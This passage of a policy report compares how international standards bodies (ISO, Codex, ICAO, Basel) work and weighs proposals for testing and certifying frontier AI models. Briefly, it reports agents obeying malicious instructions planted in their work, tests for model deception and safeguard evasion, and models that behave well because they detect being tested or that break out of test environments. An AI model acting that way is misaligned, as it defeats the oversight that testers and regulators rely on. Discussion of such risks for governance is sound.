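Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for a large American technology company, according to Oweke. That is a small minority, and a panel with nobody from industry would know less about frontier models. Tucker and colleagues object more to the panel's failure to publish declarations of its members' interests, since such declarations are normal elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports,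 and an IPCC committee reviews them confidentially. Tucker and colleagues recommend a searchable database like the European Medicines Agency's, along with a standing committee that can exclude members from topics where they have a conflict of interest.

Tucker and colleagues also object to how the panel handles disagreement. The General Assembly asked it to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, yet the report presents mostly consensus. Ressa described it as the minimum that all the members agree on, but according to the report itself, members only broadly agree and none has to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which findings were contentious or why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much space. Tucker and colleagues note that these topics are the research interests of some of the most prominent members, though they say they have no evidence of capture and do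 not doubt these members' integrity. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

Oweke traces some of these problems to the founding resolution. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text that did not specify how the panel would get its rules of procedure. In the IPCC and the biodiversity platform, an assembly of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest and preparing reports.

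The UN's main reply is that the members have the legal status of "experts on mission". Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN rules govern their conduct. This deals with orders from an employer, but not with shares, research grants or the hope of a future job. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Publishing the declarations would take little effort and would answer much of the criticism.

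Other critics think the panel is too timid. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, wants it to name the ownership and business models of large technology companies as its central finding. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to how the panel describes responsibility for the technology. If the panel satisfied these critics, it would probably lose some of the governments it is trying to reach.

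### The price of distance from governments

During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts. Oweke, who represented them, reports that richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely won. Oweke warns that scientists completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore.

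The IPCC's experience supports this concern, since governments find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have approved. No government has approved anything in the UN panel's reports. The ozone panels have managed without such approval, but governments needed their answers for decisions they were about to take. The UN panel says it will take account of the Global Dialogue's results and is ready for new tasks from member states. But the Dialogue makes no rules, and its current mandate covers only one more session, in May 2027. The panel's members serve until early 2029, so the panel could lose its main audience halfway through their term.

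Morse and colleagues proposed a compromise in which a council of governments would review the annual report and could add footnotes but not change the text. Under this rule, the countries that objected to the IPCC's emissions figures in 2014 could have recorded their objections, and the figures would have stayed in the summary. The drawback is that a government could add a footnote without endorsing the rest of the report, and would remain free to ignore it.

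## How international standards become rules in trade, food and aviation

Governments often leave the technical detail of rules to standards bodies. The largest is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, one per country. It has produced about 21,000 standards since 1947, on subjects from shipping containers to quality management. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical equipment and runs a joint committee with ISO on information technology. Governments can write these voluntary standards into law, as Kerry (2024) explains in *Small Yards, Big Tents*.

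Voluntary standards can also gain force in other ways. Trade treaties favour governments that follow international standards, the aviation treaty obliges states to apply them, and bank regulators copy each other's standards without any treaty.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

National bodies that take an active part in a committee nominate experts, who write the text in a working group. The joint rules of the two organisations, ISO/IEC (2026), set out these stages:

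| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Active members vote on whether to start; two-thirds must agree, and at least four or five must supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | No separate limit |
| Committee | National bodies comment, and the chair judges whether they agree | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | All national bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
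| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text | 6 weeks |
| Publication | Staff correct errors and publish | Up to 6 weeks |

Committees work by consensus, which is a weaker requirement here than in climate talks. The chair looks for general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest group on a substantial issue. Objectors have a right to be heard but no veto.

In the later votes, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from active committee members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical reasons. In February 2010 a draft of ISO 26000, a guide to social responsibility, got 60 votes in favour and 18 against. 26k-estimation (2010), a participant's website, calculated that 23.1% of the votes were negative and that two more countries voting no would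 have defeated the draft.

The default voting and comment periods add up to about nine months if every draft passes the first time, but ISO standards take much longer in practice. The World Bank's *International Standards Development Organizations* gives averages ranging from 2.0 years for food and agriculture to 3.2 years for security and safety. The average for information technology is 2.3 years. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year.

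Wide participation accounts for little of the delay. The World Bank found that each additional country on a committee was associated with about three more days of work, so 30 more countries would add only about three months.

### Who writes the text

Low-income countries take part in 7% of active ISO technical committees, and high-income countries in 84%. In a survey by the World Bank and ISO, the median high-income country sent 58 delegates to committee meetings in 2024, while the median low-income country sent one. Most delegates from high-income countries work for private companies. In information technology, industry supplies 69% of committee members. According to Kerry, people from EU countries hold most secretariat posts in ISO and IEC.

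Companies know the technology and can pay for engineers' time, so a committee without them would write worse standards. Kerry reports that committees have mostly weeded out weak proposals, including Chinese ones meant to game the process. But a company that cares enough about one vote can pack the national committees. In 2007, when Microsoft was seeking ISO and IEC approval for its Office file format, more than 20 firms, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted in favour. The Swedish standards body then annulled the vote, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support for taking part. The draft narrowly failed internationally, with 26% of all votes against. It passed the following year after revisions, and ISO and IEC rejected appeals from Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela.

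CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026), an interview from the European standards bodies, lists sponsored delegates, partnerships between national standards bodies, and online meetings as remedies for weak participation by poorer countries. These probably help, but travel costs are only part of the problem. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core standards, is open to anyone and makes its decisions by email, but the World Bank reports that 80% of the task force's participants in 2024 came from Europe and North America. Regular participants spend about nine hours a week on its work, which few people can do unless an employer pays them.

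Readers often have to buy standards, even those the law relies on. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* reports about 22 million Swiss francs from royalties and sales in 2024, nearly as much as from membership fees. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public had a right to see standards that supported EU law on toy safety. Free access would be fairer, but standards bodies would need other funding to replace the income from sales.

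### Trade law and the word "sardines"

WTO members limit their tariffs, so a government that wants to protect its own producers may be tempted to write a product rule that foreign goods fail. Nontariff measures, which include such rules, now cover nearly all world trade, according to the World Bank.

Two WTO agreements from 1995 use international standards to distinguish genuine regulation from disguised protectionism. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires members to base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. If a government follows the standard, WTO judges presume that its regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The other agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, works in much the same way. For food, it relies on the Codex Alimentarius Commission,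 a standards body run by two UN agencies. Members can set stricter requirements than Codex recommends if they have a scientific justification.

In 2002 a Codex standard decided a dispute between Peru and the European Union. A 1989 EU regulation allowed only *Sardina pilchardus*, a species from the Mediterranean and nearby waters, to be sold as preserved sardines. Peru exports a Pacific relative, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex standard covers both species and 19 others. It reserves plain "sardines" for the European fish but lets sellers call the others "X sardines", where X is a country, a region, the species or its common name. Peru could have sold its fish as "Peruvian sardines" under the Codex standard, but EU law forbade it.

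The WTO's *European Communities* (2002), the report of its appeal judges, rejected the EU's main defences:

- The EU said that its regulation was older than the TBT Agreement. The judges replied that the duty to use international standards covers old regulations that are still in force.
- The EU argued that only a standard adopted by consensus should count. Just Food's *WTO confirms illegal nature of EU norms for sardine trade names* reports that it also complained that few countries had approved this one. The judges noted that ISO and IEC's own definition of a standard requires consensus and that the TBT negotiators had left this out, presumably on purpose. In any case, nobody had shown that Codex lacked consensus.
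- The EU said that it had used the Codex standard as a basis, because it had copied the part about *Sardina pilchardus*. The judges held that a government must consider all the relevant parts, and that a regulation cannot have a standard as its basis if the two contradict each other.
- The EU claimed that the standard would not protect consumers or fair competition. The judges made Peru prove that it would, which was a win for the EU on the burden of proof, but found that Peru had done so.

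*Trade Description of Sardines*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative, records that Peru and the EU settled in July 2003. The EU amended its regulation so that companies could sell other species as sardines if the label added the scientific name.

The prospect of such cases makes governments fight harder over what goes into a standard. In 1995, Codex members adopted limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29, while the EU banned the hormones. In 2012, they approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 to 67. Codex is also slow. Countries have set limits for 1,144 pesticides on rice, but the World Bank counts only 66 Codex limits, so exporters have no international standard to appeal to for most of them.

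WTO members must announce draft regulations that could affect trade if the drafts differ from international standards or no such standard exists. Members file more than 4,000 notices a year under the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Agreement. Some governments announce very little, and exporters may learn of a new rule only when customs officers stop their goods.

Trade law would support an AI standard less than it supports a food standard. The TBT Agreement covers products, and a company that lets foreign customers use its model over the internet is probably selling a service. WTO rules on services give international standards much less weight. A standard set by a group that countries can't freely join might not qualify as an international standard under the TBT Agreement. In 2012 the WTO's appeal judges held that an agreement on dolphin-safe tuna fishing did not qualify because new countries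 could join only by invitation.

Trade law also doesn't make lax governments stricter. Peru could use the TBT Agreement to challenge the EU for going beyond Codex, but no WTO member can use it to make another regulate something it prefers to leave alone. Following an AI safety standard would give a government some protection from trade complaints, but trade law wouldn't stop another country from hosting unregulated developers.

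### Aviation: standards with a treaty behind them

Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, states must apply the organisation's minimum aviation standards or notify it of any differences. ICAO also issues "recommended practices", which are only advice.

According to Microsoft, a commission of 19 experts at ICAO assigns each proposed standard to one of its technical panels. The Council then adopts the finished text by a two-thirds vote. States have three months to object, and the standard takes effect unless a majority do. Each state then puts it into national law, which can cause further delay.

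ICAO usually takes about two years to adopt a standard, and airlines then need time to comply. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, the ICAO Council adopted a standard in November 2015 for tracking aircraft over oceans every 15 minutes. It applied from November 2018, nearly five years after the disappearance. That delay is tolerable for aircraft because airlines fly them for decades.

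ICAO began auditing states in 1996 at their request and made the audits compulsory in 1999. Auditors ask the national aviation authority several hundred questions about its laws, inspectors, pilot licensing, airworthiness checks and accident investigations. A country's score is the percentage of satisfactory answers. The world average in recent years has been just under 70%, with some countries below 20% and others above 95%. In its 2020–2022 safety plan, ICAO asked every state to reach 75% by 2022, but many did not.

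ICAO itself does not penalize a country for a low score, but other governments may respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does its own checks against ICAO standards and puts each country in Category 1 (compliant) or Category 2 (not compliant). It downgraded Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. According to Microsoft, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. Mexico regained its Category 1 rating in September 2023, with technical help from the FAA. The EU publishes a list of airlines that it bans from its airspace.

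Thailand fared worse. ICAO announced a significant safety concern in 2015 after an audit, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The FAA downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December and did not restore it until April 2025.

These consequences work because the American and European markets are valuable and aircraft have to land to serve them. A government can turn away a foreign airline much more easily than it can stop its citizens from using a foreign AI model. Large purchases, such as cloud contracts or chips, would be easier to restrict than citizens' use.

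Disclosure is the weakest part of the system. ICAO's audits have found that most states lack an effective procedure for identifying and reporting their differences from ICAO standards, so when a state reports none, it may comply or it may not have checked. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 pilots held suspect licences, a problem Pakistan's own investigators had uncovered. Within days the EU barred Pakistan's national airline, and it kept the ban in place for more than four years. Pakistan eventually cancelled 50 licences.

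Poor countries struggle with audits because inspectors are expensive and airlines can outbid governments for them. Some East and West African states share inspectors through regional agencies. A similar arrangement would make sense for AI testing.

Regulators in rich countries can fail too. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and other regulators largely accepted the result. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. A country can have a good audit score and still rely too much on the company it is supposed to check, and mutual recognition can then spread its mistakes to other countries.

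ICAO has also had less success where states' economic interests differ. Microsoft reports that China and Russia refused to join the voluntary first phase of ICAO's scheme for offsetting airlines' carbon emissions, arguing that the targets were unfair to developing countries.

### The Basel bank rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has no treaty, and under its charter, its decisions have no legal force. Central bank governors from the largest Western economies and Japan created it in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad. It now includes central banks and regulators from 28 jurisdictions.

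The committee's best-known standard, from 1988, required banks to fund part of their lending with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. The minimum was 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. A $100 loan to a company counted in full, so the bank needed $8 of capital. A mortgage of the same size counted for half, so it required $4, and a loan to the government of a rich country required none. Twelve countries negotiated the standard, and more than 100 eventually adopted it.

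Pressure from large markets also helped here. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a joint capital rule that they might apply to foreign banks in their territory. This gave Japan, whose banks were expanding abroad with little capital, a strong reason to negotiate. The committee finished the standard 18 months later. Since 1991, a foreign bank that wants to open a branch in the United States has normally had to show that its home regulator supervises it properly. In Microsoft's volume, Julia Morse also points out that regulators who meet regularly find it easier to work together, though such networks can become clubs of rich countries.

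Poorer countries often adopt rules they had no part in writing. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones et al., 2020) found that some governments did so mainly to reassure foreign investors and regulators, even when the rules were too complex for their own banking systems.

The second version of the standard, in 2004, let large banks use their own models to calculate how risky their loans were. The banks had lobbied for this and had an interest in low estimates. In 2013 the committee asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers and found that differences between their models could move a bank's reported capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. In 2017 it limited how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. AI developers who design their own safety tests have a similar conflict of interest,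 and regulators have no equivalent of the 32-bank comparison for most of those tests.

National regulators can also delay or weaken what they agreed in Basel. The 2017 changes were due to start in 2022, but the EU applied most of them in 2025 and Britain chose 2027. American regulators proposed their version in 2023. After a fierce campaign by the banks, they offered to cut the planned increase in capital for the largest banks by about half, but they finalized neither version.

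The Basel Committee reviews its members' rules and publishes the results. In 2014 it judged the EU "materially non-compliant", its second-lowest grade, but could do nothing more. The standards also formally cover only internationally active banks, which leaves governments free to exempt others. In 2019 American regulators exempted Silicon Valley Bank and others of its size from the Basel rule requiring banks to hold enough assets they can sell quickly. The bank collapsed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve later estimated that the bank would have fallen short of the full rule in the months before its collapse.

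AI regulators could set up a body like the Basel Committee faster than they could negotiate a treaty, because it would not need ratification. But the committee's members had legal power over banks before they agreed on common rules. They could inspect a bank's books, order it to raise capital and, in most countries, take away its licence. The EU has some comparable powers over the developers of general-purpose AI models. Most other governments would have to pass laws giving their officials such powers before those officials could coordinate how to use them.

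## Standards and testing bodies for frontier AI

An AI company can already get certified under an international standard, but the certificate covers how the company manages its work, not what its models can do. A few government institutes test frontier models, mostly with the developers' permission. No international rule requires a developer to pass such a test before releasing a model. In the summer of 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies each proposed a body to set such a rule.

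### Standards for how companies work

ISO and IEC set up SC 42, a joint committee on AI, in 2017. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) calls it the most established body in the field, but notes that it is slow and works only on what its members propose. The committee began with terminology and moved on to risk management. By 2024, standards bodies had produced much less on how to measure or test AI systems.

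The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. A company that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company can leave some out if it explains why. An outside auditor can then certify the company, normally for three years with a check each year.

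Under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, a company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. In 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. An auditor applying the standard would have checked that Anthropic had a process for assessing such risks but would not have needed to run the model, so two developers could hold the same certificate even if one had a far more dangerous model.

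Aviation regulators certify both products and procedures. The FAA approves an aircraft design after tests and separately approves the factory's production system. AI has an international standard for procedures but nothing comparable for products. Tests of AI models also have limits, because each test covers one model with one set of safeguards, and the developer can change either a week later.

The EU wanted standards separate from ISO's to support its AI Act. European Commission researchers thought the existing ones dealt too much with risks to organisations, whereas the Act protects people's health, safety and rights. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to cover ten subjects by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The two bodies then cut some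 of their usual steps to finish the main standards by late 2026. The EU has postponed the duties that these standards support to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Those standards cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and barely apply to frontier models. For those models, the Commission has a code of practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it in about ten months, much faster than the standards committees worked, partly because no national bodies had to vote on the text. Companies that sign must test their most capable models for four dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must usually bring in outside evaluators too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

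Much of the ITU's work on AI testing has been in medicine. From 2018 to 2023, it ran a group with the World Health Organization in which more than 20 teams worked on benchmarks for medical AI, using test data that developers had not seen. The ITU is a less obvious choice for testing frontier AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* cites complaints that the ITU's loose procedures let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that some large American companies left as a result.

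### The government institutes that test models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was founded in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

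The network has run three joint testing exercises:

- In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had to use. This was a pilot.
- For the Paris summit in February 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from English to Telugu, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. How well the safeguards held depended on the language and the type of harm. Automated graders also disagreed with human ones, more in some languages than in others.
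- In July 2025 they tested AI agents, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain on hacking. The organisers said that they were studying how to run such tests, not how capable the models were. One lesson was that testers need to read the full record of what an agent did, because a pass or fail mark can hide the reason.

The exercises resembled the early work of a measurement laboratory, which has to establish that two teams running the same test get the same answer. None of them decided whether a company could release a model. The published participant lists for the second and third exercises include every founding member except the United States.

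*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he once worked for Anthropic. The institute has nevertheless shown that testers do not always need a developer's consent. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.

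*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests dividing the work among three groups. Institutes in allied countries would write tests and safety thresholds, because they have the expertise and can agree quickly. A group that included both the United States and China would work on subjects that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. SC 42 would handle standards that need the widest support. This seems sensible, although a threshold written only by allies would not bind the developers of China's open-weight models.

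### What the three company heads proposed

The US government forced Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026, and the company then had to negotiate their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to limit its next model at first to partners the government had vetted. All three company heads published their plans within about five weeks that summer.

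In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares frontier models to aircraft. He wants a qualified third party to test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic also proposes fines tied to global revenue.

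In Amodei's essay, the third party tests the model, while in the company's summary, developers test their own models and an independent evaluator publishes a review of those tests. The difference is important because a reviewer can catch bad reasoning but may miss a danger that nobody tested for.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, who co-wrote the 2023 call for an agency like the IAEA, repeated the idea at the New Delhi summit in February, as Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* reports. On 1 July he proposed in the *Financial Times* a US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. The forum would agree on standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The founders of the IAEA offered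 a similar bargain, nuclear technology in return for safeguards. The IAEA can send inspectors to an enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model, as SiliconANGLE points out.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It would define a "frontier" model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, and developers would submit such models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous knowledge of hacking and biology, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would update its tests roughly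 every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

| | Amodei | Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Aviation regulator | IAEA, aviation and finance | Stockbrokers' regulator |
| Who writes the tests | A government agency, or private evaluators it authorises | Governments, independent experts and others in the forum | The new body, at first in consultation with the companies |
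| Who pays | Developers engage evaluators; governments and industry ensure funding | No funding plan in press accounts | Mostly the AI companies |
| What is mandatory | Testing, from the start | Following the rules, in return for access | Nothing at first; later, passing before release in the US |
| Who can stop a release | The government | The forum can withhold access | The new body, in the second phase |

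FINRA, the US brokers' regulator, is a poor precedent for the voluntary first phase of Hassabis's proposal, because American law requires nearly all firms that sell securities to the public to join it. If membership had been voluntary, FINRA would have had little power over the worst brokers.

The three differ most over China. Hassabis would apply the same tests to any frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open, so a Chinese company could sell in the United States if its model passed. It is less clear whether Altman would include China. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters at the G7 summit in June that the forum was for "the different democratic countries", according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). But in a later article, Altman offered access to any nation that took part and followed the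 rules.

Amodei's June essay proposes the most exclusive arrangement, a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join once they met its conditions, which include rejecting AI-powered repression, so China could be kept out even if its models were safe. By November, Amodei was more open to cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents.

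### Objections to letting the industry pay

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that governments should accept the companies' offer only if civil society helps write the standards and compliance is mandatory. Wheeler also wants rules on how companies treat competitors, such as whether they give other developers access to computing power. In his view, technical standards alone would solve the companies' problem of conflicting national laws and let governments appear to be acting.

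Wheeler was responding to the company heads' remarks at the G7 summit. Two weeks later, Hassabis's proposal included a route to mandatory testing but no date for it, which met half of the second condition. Yoshua Bengio told *Fortune* that a clear and precise plan for the transition to mandatory testing was essential. Hassabis did not address the point about competition. The proposed board has seats for independent experts, industry, government and open-source developers, but none for consumer or civil rights groups.

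Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, worry more about funding. Two of them held senior AI posts at the US National Security Agency and the national standards institute. They compare a testing body funded by AI companies' fees to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the firms they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis told Axios that most of the board would be independent. FINRA has the same safeguard but still draws complaints, Kahn reports. A consultancy found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved FINRA's label for high-risk brokers, but FINRA had not applied the label to any firm in its first year.

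Nguyen and colleagues would separate the work by who pays for it:

- Only neutral money, with none from AI companies, would pay for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested".
- Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software.
- Public-interest institutions would run the tests, combining experts on national security with experts on civil rights.

A single multi-year agreement would also cover both funding and access, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Access would include unreleased models that the company uses internally. This protects against capture better than an independent board does, but someone would have to find neutral funding, and the history of international secretariats is not encouraging.

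Testing frontier AI creates a secrecy problem that brokers' regulators never had. A body that tested every frontier model before release would know which models could break into which systems, and foreign spies would badly want this knowledge. If intelligence agencies took over the tests to protect it, outsiders would have to take the results on trust. Nguyen and colleagues propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for a small group of officials. They also expect allies to resist an American arbiter funded by industry, and would reserve seats for them.

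Another worry is that strict rules would help the companies that asked for them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through certification, as Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* notes, but smaller developers do not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare small firms. A start-up would lose these exemptions once its models reached the frontier or it grew past the thresholds. Karpf's (2026) *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* raises the related issue of motives, observing that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race.

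*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, by Wendy Hall and co-authors, accepts that Altman's forum would be better than leaving every country to improvise. It still argues for an international agency instead, on the grounds that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

### The White House accord

Hassabis hoped to have the new body running before the end of 2026. According to Kahn, Bloomberg reported in July that the White House was considering one under the SEC. In September the administration produced a lighter arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed it on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that President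 Trump called "morally binding". The pact leaves open later laws.

The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. It set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies later agreed with a White House task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

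The companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is an odd order. Those standards are also internal, so each company can write its own. An auditor could then confirm that each of the six companies was following its own rules, much as a 42001 auditor might, without comparing how dangerous their models were. Stan adds that the companies have no deadline for completing the audits.

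Anthropic has gone further by letting in embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could see internal models and test results that a visiting auditor would miss, but so far their access depends on the company's goodwill. Amodei wants a law to require such evaluators at every frontier developer, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

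### Certifying countries instead of models

An American body could keep an untested model off the American market, but it could not stop another country from hosting the developer. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues had proposed a way to deal with this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They called it jurisdictional certification. It would work like this:

1. States create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for how a country should regulate civilian AI.
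2. Each state puts the standards into national law and sets up a regulator to enforce them on developers.
3. The international body examines the country's laws and regulator, and certifies the country if they are good enough. It does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They also stop exporting important inputs, such as specialised AI chips, to those countries.
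6. Applying both bans can itself be a condition of certification, so a country that keeps trading with outsiders risks becoming one.

Trager and colleagues borrowed from ICAO's audits and the Financial Action Task Force, whose blacklist makes banks wary of dealing with the countries on it. Their plan suits a field in which private companies hold the technology, because the treaty binds states and each state regulates its own firms. International inspectors never need to see the model weights. China could join on the same terms as any other country, which is not true of Amodei's coalition.

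The import ban looks hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. As AI spreads through ordinary office work, the ban would cover nearly all goods from an uncertified country. Governments might then limit it to AI services and large cloud contracts, but that would hurt the country less. The chip ban is more practical, since few companies make the most advanced chips, though it would have little effect on a country that had enough chips of its own. Neither ban would stop people from downloading open weights.

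The body would also have to be willing to fail a powerful country. If it refused to certify the United States, its members' agreement with each other would require them to ban American AI that most of their companies use, so the body would probably find a way to pass the United States. A certificate would be only as reliable as the national regulator behind it, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

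### Can anyone write the standards yet?

All these schemes need some agreement on what counts as a safe model. Nguyen and colleagues share the UN panel's doubts about benchmarks. They add that testers often do not report how uncertain their results are, and that a certificate for one version of a model may not be valid for the next. They recommend certifying a company's processes, monitoring continuously, and describing any early test results as provisional.

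On its own, that advice leads back to something like ISO/IEC 42001. Amodei also warns in a footnote that a fixed list of safety requirements is likely to direct 95% of compliance effort to items that turn out to matter very little, while omitting some of the biggest risks. His company, Anthropic, has seen this happen several times with its voluntary safety policy, which it can rewrite. A treaty or an ISO standard would be much harder to correct.

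Some standards can be set without knowing how dangerous a model is. Governments could already agree on how testers should report their work: how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were on, and how much the results varied. The network's joint exercises suggest that such differences matter. In 2024 the US standards institute listed shared testing practices and incident response plans among the subjects ready for standards, and methods for explaining a model's workings among those that needed more research. A rule giving outside evaluators access before release is also possible now, because it does not have to specify what they must find.

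Pass marks are harder to set, and how hard depends on the danger. For hacking, testers can give a model a realistic network and see whether it gets in. For biological weapons, they cannot ethically run the decisive experiment, so they rely on quizzes and harmless laboratory tasks. For loss of control, a model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. In each case, failing a test is much stronger evidence of danger than passing is of safety. A regulator could reasonably stop the release of a model that broke out of a test environment, but should not certify a model as safe because it stayed inside.

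Any pass mark would need frequent revision, and ISO's usual pace would be far too slow. At the rate METR measured, AI time horizons would nearly double even between the quarterly updates that Hassabis proposes. A treaty or law could therefore specify who sets the tests, how often the testing body must update them and what happens to a model that fails, and leave the tests and passing scores to that body.

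## Nuclear and chemical inspection: how verification works in practice

Inspectors from the IAEA and the OPCW (the chemical weapons organisation) start from what a state declares and are good at checking it. Finding what a state has left out is much harder and has required separate legal powers.

### The steps of IAEA safeguards

The NPT requires every party without nuclear weapons to sign a safeguards agreement covering all its nuclear material. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) have no such duty, though each lets the IAEA inspect some civilian facilities. The strictest inspections therefore apply to states that have given up the weapon. For them, the system works roughly like this:

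1. The state tells the IAEA about every facility that will handle nuclear material. Under the current rule it must send design information as soon as it decides to build. The older rule allowed it to wait until 180 days before the material arrived.
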